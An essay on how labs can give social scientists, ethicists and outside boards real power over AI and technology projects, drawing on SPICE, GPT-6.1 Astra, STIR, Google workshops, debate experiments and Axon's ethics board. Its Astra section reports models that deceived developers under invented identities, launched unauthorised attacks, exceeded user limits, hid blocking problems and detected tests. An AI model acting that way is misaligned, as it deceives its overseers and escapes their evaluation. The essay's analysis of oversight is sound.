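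The conditions are more exact than those of the SPICE gate, but the judges are less independent. A bigger difference is that OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that made a million teenagers lonelier, or a hiring tool that discriminated, would fall far below its thresholds. The first version, in 2023, tracked persuasion, which is a subject for psychologists, but the 2025 version left it to other policies, such as the terms of use. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

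Labs will need social science to judge that threshold. They have to decide whose beliefs to measure, over how long and against what comparison, and the result depends heavily on how the study is set up, as Velez and colleagues found when they compared open and covert persuasion. For the thresholds on biology and hacking, labs mainly need biologists and security specialists.

Climate researchers have already argued about whether thresholds are the right tool. Two of them proposed banning experiments whose physical effect exceeds a certain limit and leaving alone those below a second, much lower limit. SPICE's two baths of water would have fallen well below any such lower limit. Stilgoe and colleagues object that people will disagree about where to put the line, and that a line drawn by scientists will not win public trust by itself. The objection also applies to AI, where a lab can respect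 every threshold in its framework without asking whether a research venture is worth pursuing. The SPICE panel's fourth criterion was softer than a threshold, but it made the researchers describe what they were working towards.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell just short of the bar for safety. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether it would stay within the limits users set and report accurately on what it had done, according to Geo News (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons publicly. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and that OpenAI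 apparently made the decision alone.

Giving up a finished product was a real sacrifice, since the announcement came a day before OpenAI's conference for developers and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The company was probably sincere. But there is no sign that social scientists or anyone outside the company had a part in the decision, so although it is evidence that a lab can stop itself, it is little help in judging whether others can stop it.

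The decision also stopped a release rather than the research. OpenAI said it would keep building versions of GPT-6 from the same base model while it worked on the faults. Jackson notes that the company had separately paused development of some other models over similar concerns, which comes closer to a gate on research. An unreleased model can still do harm. Jackson points to repeated incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations because the company had failed to secure its models internally.

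In November, OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra and a model called Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), it reported that both took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work and scored about the same as that model on most other alignment tests. GPT-6 Astra is a weak standard for comparison. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

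In two of OpenAI's tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI greatly reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding tool, which Kletz would call a procedural control rather than a change in the model. The system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. That makes the next gate harder to run, because a panel needs evidence of how a model behaves when it hasn't detected a test.

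### Putting outsiders at the gate

Researchers who welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout mostly wanted someone outside the company to make the next such decision. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford calls for independent oversight and points out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what its two grounds meant. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compares the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and finds it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to sell it. The comparison also supports the case for outside oversight and limits, since carmakers do not set the legal standard for brakes.

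Some of this is starting to happen. In late 2026 AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and the industry plans a body to set standards. Illinois has gone further, becoming the first US state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

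An auditor normally checks whether a company has kept to a standard, so it matters who writes the standard. If the standard is the company's own framework, the auditor can catch a skipped test but can't object that nobody tested for emotional dependence. A standards body could add such harms, but if it left them out, every member company would still have a certificate showing that it had done what was required. Barez says people still have to work out how to use third-party evaluators without letting companies capture regulation for their own benefit.

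OpenAI shelved one version of Astra in September and released the next in November. An annual audit would review most such decisions months afterwards, when it could improve the procedure but not change the result. To stop a release, an auditor would need to see the evidence beforehand and have the power to make the company wait. SPICE's panel had that power because the research councils kept the money. It helps anyone setting up or judging an audit to know who pays the auditor, who can dismiss them, whether they may publish their findings, and whether the company has to wait for the report.

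### How gates fail

Vague criteria are the easiest fault to spot and probably the most common. Almost any competent team can meet a criterion such as "mechanisms have been identified". A lab can test its wording by writing down, before the stage begins, a result that would stop the project. If the people drafting the gate can't think of such a result or can't agree on one, the gate gives them no agreed basis for stopping the project. For the companion chatbot, the result might be that lonely teenagers in a trial spent less time with friends after a month of use than a comparison group did. Psychologists would have to choose the measure and how large a difference would stop the project, and the product team would have to accept both in advance.

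Companies also rewrite thresholds as they approach them. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model was about to need, dropping the requirement to protect against theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems. In February 2026 it replaced its promise to pause training whenever safeguards fell short with a weaker one. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly says it is doing so and still protects people better than the rival does.

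Some of these changes may be improvements. The first thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and a lab that could never revise them would have to enforce its mistakes. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat, particularly when the company changes a threshold just before it needs the change. One remedy is to apply the old rule to any model already in training and the new rule only to later ones. Another is to require someone who gains nothing from the release to approve the change.

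A gate can also come after the money is spent. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it failed, so the company had more reason to repair it than to ask whether it should have started. Moving the gate earlier only partly solves this, because the lab then knows less about possible harms. Stilgoe credits this dilemma to David Collingridge. A series of gates is a reasonable compromise. Macnaghten places them along a curve of rising investment, starting with a gate zero before much money has gone in. In an AI lab, gate zero could be the ranking that decides which projects get computing power, and each later share could depend on what the team has learned since.

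Researchers have a legitimate complaint when a panel neither approves nor stops their project. Hunt's team waited until its experiment was no longer worth doing, and nobody had to take responsibility for refusing it. A panel should have a deadline and should have to give its reasons, including when it asks for more consultation. If the deadline passes without a decision, the money should not be released, since otherwise a panel could approve a project by failing to meet. The team should then be able to demand a decision from whoever appointed the panel.

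Strict gates can also lead researchers to hide their work. After the Swedish flight was called off, one of the leaders of SCoPEx concluded that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way", as Legal Planet reports. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico without any review panel, until the Mexican government announced a ban. An AI company can avoid scrutiny even more easily, because an experiment on its own computers needs no launch site and can't be seen by neighbours. A gate in a lab therefore depends on somebody inside knowing which projects exist and being willing to report any that bypass it.

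## Putting social scientists and ethicists inside technical teams

Reviewers and gate panels see a project only a few times, mostly through what its researchers write. Someone who works beside the researchers can ask about smaller choices that never appear on a form, such as which recordings to discard or which experiment to try next. Labs have brought in social scientists and ethicists for this as visitors, workshop leaders and permanent staff.

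### A visitor in the lab

Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), in which a social scientist or philosopher joins a laboratory for some weeks and talks researchers through their decisions as they make them. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2011) describes a programme that sent each of ten doctoral students to two comparable laboratories, nearly always in different countries.

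*What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) gives a detailed account. Schuurbiers, one of the ten, worked with PhD students in molecular biology, first in Delft in the Netherlands and then in Tempe, Arizona. The procedure had five steps.

1. The visitor interviews the researchers about their goals, who makes the decisions, and what benefits to society the project is meant to have. A comparison group gives the same interviews but otherwise has no contact with the visitor.
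2. For about 12 weeks, the visitor spends 8 to 12 hours a week in the lab and goes to group meetings.
3. At regular sessions, the visitor and a researcher take one current decision and go through four things: the opportunity (what there is to decide), the considerations, the alternatives and the likely outcomes.
4. The visitor draws a diagram of how the decisions led to one another. The researcher corrects it, and they discuss a new draft at the next session.
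5. The visitor presents the observations to the whole group and repeats the first interviews.

The third step would transfer easily to AI. Suppose an engineer is about to cut the silent stretches from a speech recogniser's training recordings. The opportunity is cleaning the data, and the considerations are probably speed and cost. When the visitor asks for alternatives, the engineer might suggest cutting only the silence at the start and end of each recording. Asking about outcomes leads the two of them to consider who pauses in the middle of a sentence, and so to think of people who stutter, even if the visitor didn't have them in mind beforehand.

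Researchers make decisions, though they often begin by denying it. One laboratory director told a visitor, "We don't really make decisions around here". In Delft, a student had to choose between inserting a human gene and a mouse gene into a micro-organism. The student discussed only technical matters with the supervisors, such as whether the genetic material was available. In a session with Schuurbiers, the student admitted to avoiding the human gene partly because it meant putting "a piece of human in a micro-organism". The session brought this moral consideration into the open but did not change the choice.

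### Lab coats

The clearest change Schuurbiers documents concerned safety. Several researchers wore two pairs of gloves to keep acrylamide, a toxic chemical, off their skin, then opened a cupboard without taking off the outer pair. Schuurbiers mentioned this at the last group meeting of the visit. The comment started a heated debate, in which some people also defended the rule on lab coats, though nobody seemed to wear one. A few days later, one researcher told Schuurbiers that several members of the lab were wearing their coats again.

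Schuurbiers had not asked for this news, which makes it more convincing than a survey answer. The researcher had been meaning to wear a coat but expected others to find it odd. "Then came your presentation", the researcher recalled, and on the following Monday a colleague was wearing a coat to protect his clothes while he sprayed nitrogen on samples. The presentation probably mattered, but one person's account can't separate its effect from that of the colleague's example. The comparison students don't help isolate the presentation's effect either, because they belonged to the same research groups and could have heard it too.

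Other visitors in the programme reported changes closer to the research. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates had found nothing in the wet part of the cycle. After the idea came up in a session with the visitor, he switched to the dry part and got revealing results. A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients. In a third laboratory, a researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous. The group could not decide, and the researcher complained that the discussion might have been a "waste of time". He later worked with the visitor on an article arguing that such discussions can reveal gaps in policy.

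A year and a half after Schuurbiers left, the director of the second laboratory said that some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not, according to Fisher and Guston. The director thought changes lasted only if they were related to what the student wanted from the research. A visitor can look for changes that also help the project, but the director's view is discouraging for anyone who wants researchers to make changes that don't.

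The method also comes late by the first test of influence, because it deals with the period between funding and use, after somebody has chosen the project. Flipse used it in industrial biotechnology to broaden research decisions in small steps, not to change them radically. Schuurbiers raised larger questions. All eight students said that research benefits society, but they found it much harder to say whether their own would. Schuurbiers accepts that these conversations were valuable mainly for the reflection, not for any visible change in practice. When Schuurbiers suggested a different experiment to one student, the student replied that the supervisor had chosen the current one. A visitor who wants to affect such choices has to spend time with supervisors too.

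### Google's moral imagination workshops

A company may not want an outsider in its laboratory for three months. Between 2019 and 2025, a group at Google instead ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 people in the company's product and research teams. Lange, Keeling and colleagues, who developed the workshops, describe what they learned from them in *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026). Their method, which they call "moral imagination", is to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and then imagine other views.

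A workshop lasts one or two days and works best with 8 to 16 people. Beforehand, the facilitators talk to whoever requested the workshop and write a story about the team's technology being used in the future. During the workshop, participants play users, regulators, people affected by the technology and people who want to abuse it. They then discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects and what they are unsure about. Finally, they write "Responsibility Objectives", specific commitments to investigate something, change a design or add a review.

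Lange and colleagues think engineers take such an exercise seriously only if they trust it on five dimensions. They identify 24 ways that trust fails, of which 20 involve one dimension each and four involve a conflict between two. The table gives one example for each dimension.

| Dimension | What participants need to believe | One way it fails | What the facilitators do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
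| Relevance | The discussion is about their own work | The story is so far in the future that nobody recognises the technology | Write the story around the team's actual project |
| Inclusivity | Anyone can speak and disagree | A senior engineer dominates and junior staff defer | Collect written answers before anyone speaks |
| Agency | The ethical questions are theirs to answer | They leave the problem to managers, lawyers or users | Return to what the team itself can change |
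| Authority | The facilitators know what they are talking about | A facilitator gets a technical point wrong | Admit the mistake and let a more technical colleague take over |
| Alignment | The exercise helps with their work | The ideas fade once the workshop is over | Put the commitments into the team's ordinary planning documents |

The last column draws on five of the nine design principles that Lange and colleagues recommend. The other four are to present the workshop as help rather than correction, challenge people without attacking them, agree openly on the workshop's goals, and explain why professionals should take part in role-play.

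These problems are ordinary, and a facilitator can often deal with them during the session. In one workshop, a senior manager presented the ethical questions as justifications for decisions already made. He also posted his thoughts in the shared chat while everyone else was supposed to be reflecting alone. The facilitators asked for written responses and called on junior engineers by name, and by the afternoon those engineers were challenging what he had said.

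The conflicts between dimensions are harder to resolve. A facilitator who thinks like an engineer gains authority but may stop questioning how engineers see the problem. Presenting ethics as good for the product wins people over but makes it awkward to say later that the product is a bad idea. The facilitators invite teams to ask whether they should pursue an aim at all, but none of the five workshops that Lange and colleagues describe in detail ended with a team giving up a project.

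Lange and colleagues found that commitments written into planning documents continued to get attention, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. This matches the Arizona director's view of what lasts, but the teams that wrote firm commitments may have been more enthusiastic from the start. Planning documents also offer limited protection. After one workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the project, and the team shelved its commitments. Lange and colleagues call the workshop's effect "resilient" because a presentation and an internal website survived, which is a generous description by the third test of influence.

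The researchers acknowledge the limits of their evidence. The teams were volunteers, so the list of failures comes only from people willing to take part. Even these teams tended to postpone workshops when a launch was close, which is when a workshop might have mattered most. The researchers worked for Google at the time and were largely judging their own programme. They did not formally measure outcomes or systematically record whether teams kept their commitments. The 24 failures are a useful checklist for planning a workshop, but they are not evidence that workshops make products safer.

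### How much say permanent staff have

Permanent staff have longer than visitors to win people's trust, but may have no more power. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Product launches took priority over their concerns. Their companies rewarded whatever could be measured, and ethics is hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. Raising problems was a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

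Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 professionals working on AI ethics in industry and found that the interviewees had little formal authority over products. They made progress by persuading product teams that a change would prepare the company for regulation or improve quality. This is sensible, and it can lead to real improvements, such as a speech recogniser that also works for people who stutter. But the approach is of little use when a product works well and is legal but still should not exist. For example, a companion chatbot that lonely teenagers can't stop using might do well on every measure of quality the company keeps.

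Newer evidence suggests that the work has become more organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, whether anyone checked a system for bias often depended on a single enthusiast, and one developer found a problem "by happenstance". Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and teams that consider bias while they are still defining the problem. User researchers now contribute evidence from users to fairness tests. At some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

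Authority has not grown to match. Deng and colleagues conclude that staff often still lack the training and support to do the work well. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies tended to require fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied mainly on interviews and only two included a controlled experiment, so they are good evidence of what staff do and what frustrates them, but weak evidence of whether the products turned out differently.

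These employees also cannot stand in for the public. One survey in the review found that a representative sample of Americans gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did.

### Experiments on how people judge arguments

The social scientists discussed so far were all trying to influence someone else's research. In OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue that part of the technical research is itself social science. Developers train AI systems on people's answers to questions about what they want, but those answers may be unreliable, and they depend on how the question is asked. For example, including the word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an action to be. A mathematically sound training method can therefore still produce a badly behaved system if it relies on mistaken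 assumptions about the people who supply the answers.

Irving and Askell's main example is debate, a proposed way to supervise an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides which has the better case. The hope is that an honest debater can expose the other's false claims, so that the judge reaches the truth without being an expert. Whether this works depends on how people respond to arguments, which has to be tested. In 2019 language models were too weak to argue about difficult questions of value, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge. Designing these experiments takes knowledge of human reasoning and bias that most machine-learning researchers don't have. OpenAI said it planned to hire full-time social scientists for the work.

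Researchers elsewhere have since run experiments of this kind, with mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them.

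Debate worked better when the debaters could answer each other. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had two human debaters reply to each other and show the judge short quotations from a text the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. More skilful debaters also seemed to make debates more accurate, while more skilful single advisers seemed to mislead judges more often. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the text nor the arguments.

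These results support Irving and Askell's claim that such methods need testing on people, since changing the format of the debate changed the outcome. They do not yet show that debate works for the questions that worried Irving and Askell most. A quotation can often prove the correct answer on a reading test, but there is no text to quote in a dispute about whether a chatbot should comfort a teenager or send them to a parent.

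Social scientists have a firmer position in a lab when they run experiments its research needs than when they give advice. A product team can launch without listening to its ethicist, but a lab that wants to know whether people can supervise a system by judging debates has to run the experiment. However, the social scientist then addresses only the narrower question of whether the method works, and someone else decides whether to build the system it will supervise.

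### The changes at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI hired Chloé Bakalar, formerly chief ethicist at Meta, in August 2025 to lead its work on AI ethics. The job covered ethical approaches to developing models, people's interactions with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. Bakalar left in July 2026 without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. A person familiar with the role told the newspaper that Bakalar had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement.

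A company spokesperson replied that "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI" and that several research teams build ethical considerations into the models. Bakalar declined to comment on leaving but had said at a recent conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility and that no developer should have a single person as its moral centre. OpenAI had also set up an outside council of experts on well-being in 2025.

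Shared responsibility is a reasonable aim, since one ethicist could not follow some 300 projects. But it usually needs someone to make sure the others do their share. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of AI agents neglected problems that no particular agent was responsible for, and that naming a safety lead helped. People may behave differently, but the Google facilitators also met engineers who assumed the legal department would deal with such problems. Neither Bakalar nor OpenAI has given a reason for Bakalar's departure, so it is not evidence that the company ignored the advice it got. But it leaves OpenAI with no publicly known person whose main job is to ask these questions.

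The dispute about the preparedness team is harder to judge. This team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams (described in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The next day an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

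In both accounts, senior people lead the work by subject. The accounts differ on whether a team still exists in any useful sense, and outsiders can't settle that from a description of who reports to whom. In the company's favour, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under this arrangement two months later, and Jain publicly explained why. Preparedness deals mainly with subjects such as biology and hacking, so for social scientists Bakalar's departure matters more.

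OpenAI had been reorganising all year. Early in 2026, it broke up its mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting all of humanity, and moved the team's seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and had left by August. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left in July, and that the company put safety and research under a single new vice-president. Each change may have had a good reason, but a social scientist who had spent a year earning these managers' trust would have had to start again with their successors, a problem the workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues complained about.

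### Terms to agree before anyone starts

If the company with the companion chatbot wants a developmental psychologist on the team, it and the psychologist should agree on five things before the psychologist starts, preferably in writing.

One question is whether the psychologist will be an employee or a visitor. A visitor doesn't depend on the company for promotion and can ask naive questions, but leaves after a few months. After the Arizona study, three of its four participants contacted Schuurbiers several times with observations and requests about the broader aspects of their work, which suggests they wanted someone to ask. An employee stays and learns which objections are worth making, but also which are unwelcome. For a product that will change for years, the company probably needs an employee, with an outside researcher visiting from time to time to look for what everyone has got used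 to.

The reporting line matters more for an employee. If the head of the chatbot project sets the psychologist's pay, the psychologist has a financial reason not to recommend delaying the launch. If the psychologist reports to a distant ethics office, the engineers may treat every visit as an inspection. As a compromise, the psychologist can work with the team every day while someone outside it handles appraisal and dismissal. OpenAI's merger of safety and research shows the same trade-off at a larger scale. It could bring safety staff closer to early decisions, but it also makes one executive responsible for both speed and caution.

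The psychologist needs to see test results and user complaints, and to attend the meetings where the team chooses what to build. If executives make some of those choices separately, such as whether the chatbot will send unprompted messages, the psychologist needs to be in their meetings too. In a lab that ranks its projects every month or two, the most valuable meeting to attend is the one where staff prepare the ranking.

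A right to publish lets outsiders check whether the arrangement works. Lange and colleagues published a frank account of their failures, but they anonymised the teams, so nobody outside Google can compare a workshop with the product that followed. To protect legitimate secrets and users' privacy, the contract can give the company a fixed period, say 60 days, to ask for the removal of confidential details, without letting it suppress a finding because it is embarrassing. A visitor can usually insist on these terms more easily than an employee can.

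Finally, the psychologist needs a right to escalate objections past the project's head to someone who can stop the project and must answer in writing by a set date. The right is of little use if people are afraid to use it. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of AI safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers said the dismissals would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Whoever is right about the breach, colleagues who don't know exactly what was forbidden will probably avoid anything close to it. The psychologist's contract should therefore state who may hear an objection, inside and outside the company, and what information the psychologist may share with them.

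## Appointing a board of outside experts

A psychologist who works for a company can lose their job for objecting too often. An advisory board, a standing group of outside experts appointed by the company, partly avoids this problem because its members earn their living elsewhere. But they know less about the company, meet only a few times a year and usually have no power to make decisions.

### What to settle before the first meeting

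Experts have the most bargaining power before they join the board, when the company wants to use their names and they can still refuse. They should settle five questions before joining.

| Question | Answer that leaves the board weak | Stronger answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the members? | An executive picks them and can drop them | The company picks the first few, who then help choose the rest, all for fixed terms |
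| What must the company refer to them? | Whatever it would like to discuss | Every product of a stated kind, before design begins and again if the intended use changes |
| What may they see? | Presentations | Test results, data sources and answers to written questions |
| May they publish? | Only with permission | Yes, after a short period for removing trade secrets |
| Does their advice bind? | The company can ignore it without comment | The company must answer in writing and wait before going ahead |

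In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition. One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Wanting a range of political opinion on such a body is reasonable, but Google had chosen all the members itself, so others had little reason to defend them. Asking staff and outside groups for nominations would probably not have made James acceptable to the petitioners, but Google would have heard the objection before announcing the names.

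Axon, an American company, took more care when it founded an AI ethics board in 2018. It makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon that 94% of US police agencies use, and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the company picked the initial members, who then suggested others for the board to ratify. Members could claim $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to run the board's business. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

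Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and to explain its algorithms and training data. Its detailed presentations took up much of the early meetings and left little time for discussion, so the company switched to sending short videos in advance. It answered every request for information, but members once learned about a product only shortly before the meeting to discuss it. They came to think that a board should be involved before design starts.

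Members signed limited non-disclosure agreements. They had to keep quiet about products in development but could speak freely once Axon made a product public. If Axon dropped a product, the details stayed confidential. A board that talks a company out of a bad idea may therefore be unable to take credit for doing so, and outsiders will hear more about the times its advice failed to stop a product.

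### Face matching on body cameras

Face matching compares a face on camera with a database to identify the person. The board spent more time on this than on any other subject in its first year. It discussed particular uses, asking what problem each would solve before considering the harms. One idea was to let officers identify drivers who had no licence with them, which could spare those drivers a trip to the police station. The board had only informal reports of how often this situation arose. Psychological research also shows that people often do not feel free to refuse a police officer, which weakens the obvious safeguard of requiring the driver's consent.

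In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed at once, but in narrower terms. According to Complex, he said Axon would not be "commercializing" such products on its body cameras "at this time".

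This advice easily passes the first test of influence, because Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much difference the decision made. Axon gave up an option and might have held back for a while anyway. Its competitor Motorola Solutions says it can also add face recognition to body cameras but has chosen not to use it to identify people. The board seems to have achieved more when Axon withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists this among the board's successes.

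### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes how the board spent the next year on the proposal. Members considered only the use they found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often resort to a gun. With a drone, they could keep their distance and still avoid shooting.

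The board designed a pilot in which a person would make every decision to fire, and a supervisor would first have to unlock the weapon. Officers would have to be at the scene, and local legislators would have to authorise the programme. Some members also wondered whether Tasers reduce the use of force at all, so Axon agreed to pay for a social scientist to review the research. Only three of the studies provided any evidence about cause and effect. In Chicago, the use of force rose by 10% overall after officers got Tasers, and the use of firearms did not fall. A British study found that officers used force 23% more often on shifts when some of them carried Tasers, though the more aggressive officers may have been the first to sign up for the training. Officers in Las Vegas did use Tasers in place of more serious force, but in a training exercise where they faced no danger.

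In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot. All the members took the possible benefit seriously, since US police shoot and kill over a thousand people a year. The four in favour thought the conditions made a trial in a few cities acceptable. The eight against replied that the conditions would depend on police agencies that often fail to enforce their own rules. Even if Axon built a lock into the weapon, it could not choose who would control that lock. The US has about 18,000 police agencies, and one study found that in any given year, Florida's agencies employed nearly 1,100 officers whom an earlier agency had fired.

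Later that month a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week after the shooting, an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company was going ahead with Taser drones, now to defend against school shootings. Axon wanted to install them in schools and connect them to surveillance cameras. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that the board had about 48 hours to respond and that Friedman repeatedly urged the company to stop. Smith announced the plan on 2 June. The press release mentioned the board's vote about 1,200 words in.

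Axon was entitled to reject the board's advice, but the members complained that it had broken its promise to consult them, because they had never assessed drones in schools. Axon could answer that it had promised to consult them before launching a product, and that the school drones were only a concept. A company and its board can avoid this argument by agreeing that the company must consult the board before public announcements and new uses as well as launches.

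Nine of the twelve members publicly resigned on 6 June, within days of the announcement. Axon paused the project, and Smith told Police Magazine that a Taser drone in schools was "an idea, not a product". The announcement had also drawn heavy criticism from outside, so the resignations may not have been the only cause. But they did stop Axon, at least for a while, after the board's vote had failed to.

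The remaining board soon disbanded. In September 2022 Axon set up a new council to advise on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice-president leads it, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. The old board's reports disappeared from Axon's website. By April 2023 the company was again describing less-lethal weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought a Belgian drone maker. In September 2023 it said it still had no armed drone for sale. The halt therefore did not last as policy, though the schools plan had not become a product.

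### The Edmonton trial

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began using Axon cameras with face recognition. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a trial that would last until the end of the month and involve up to 50 officers. The software compared faces with a database of about 7,000 people whom the police had flagged as dangerous or who had warrants for serious crimes. Officers received no alerts, and trained colleagues checked possible matches later.

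Axon's 2019 decision had lasted about six and a half years, and its wording, "at this time", had left room to reverse it. Instead of a permanent ban, the board had asked for far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and genders, evidence of benefit, and a decision made by open, democratic means. Smith told the Associated Press that the technology had become much more accurate. But Axon also accepted that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin, so it had not clearly met the condition of equal performance.

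Axon's best defence is that it needed a trial to find out whether the technology works, and that officers who get no alerts cannot arrest someone because of a false match. Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea", but saw none of the transparency that should go with it. He wanted Axon to disclose its evaluations. The police sent their privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner the day before the trial began. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes local reports that the police did not think they needed the commissioner's feedback for a trial, and that the commissioner disagreed.

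The police planned to review the results before deciding on further tests in 2026. The R Street Institute's *How Sheriffs Can Get Body Camera AI Right* (2026), published that November, discusses the trial but mentions neither results nor a second test. Meanwhile, some practical obstacles are disappearing. The 2019 board had noted that a camera's battery could not support continuous face scanning through a whole shift. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a camera with a better battery and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier generations. Axon may not use this camera for face matching, but improving technology weakens advice based on technical limits, though not the board's demand for democratic approval.

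### OpenAI's council and "adult mode"

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts, mostly in psychology, psychiatry and the study of how people use computers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says members will advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The announcement promises regular meetings but does not mention a right to publish or list products that OpenAI must refer to the council.

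OpenAI had already consulted some of the members informally about parental controls. They helped the company decide which controls to build first and how to word a message telling parents that their child may be in distress. Their advice was useful, but the company wanted this project anyway.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. Staff had no warning of the post, and the council could advise on the plan only after the company had publicly committed to it. Altman defended the plan by saying OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and wanted to treat adults like adults. According to Fortune (2025), he has also admitted to being tempted by features that would raise growth or revenue at the expense of the company's long-term goal.

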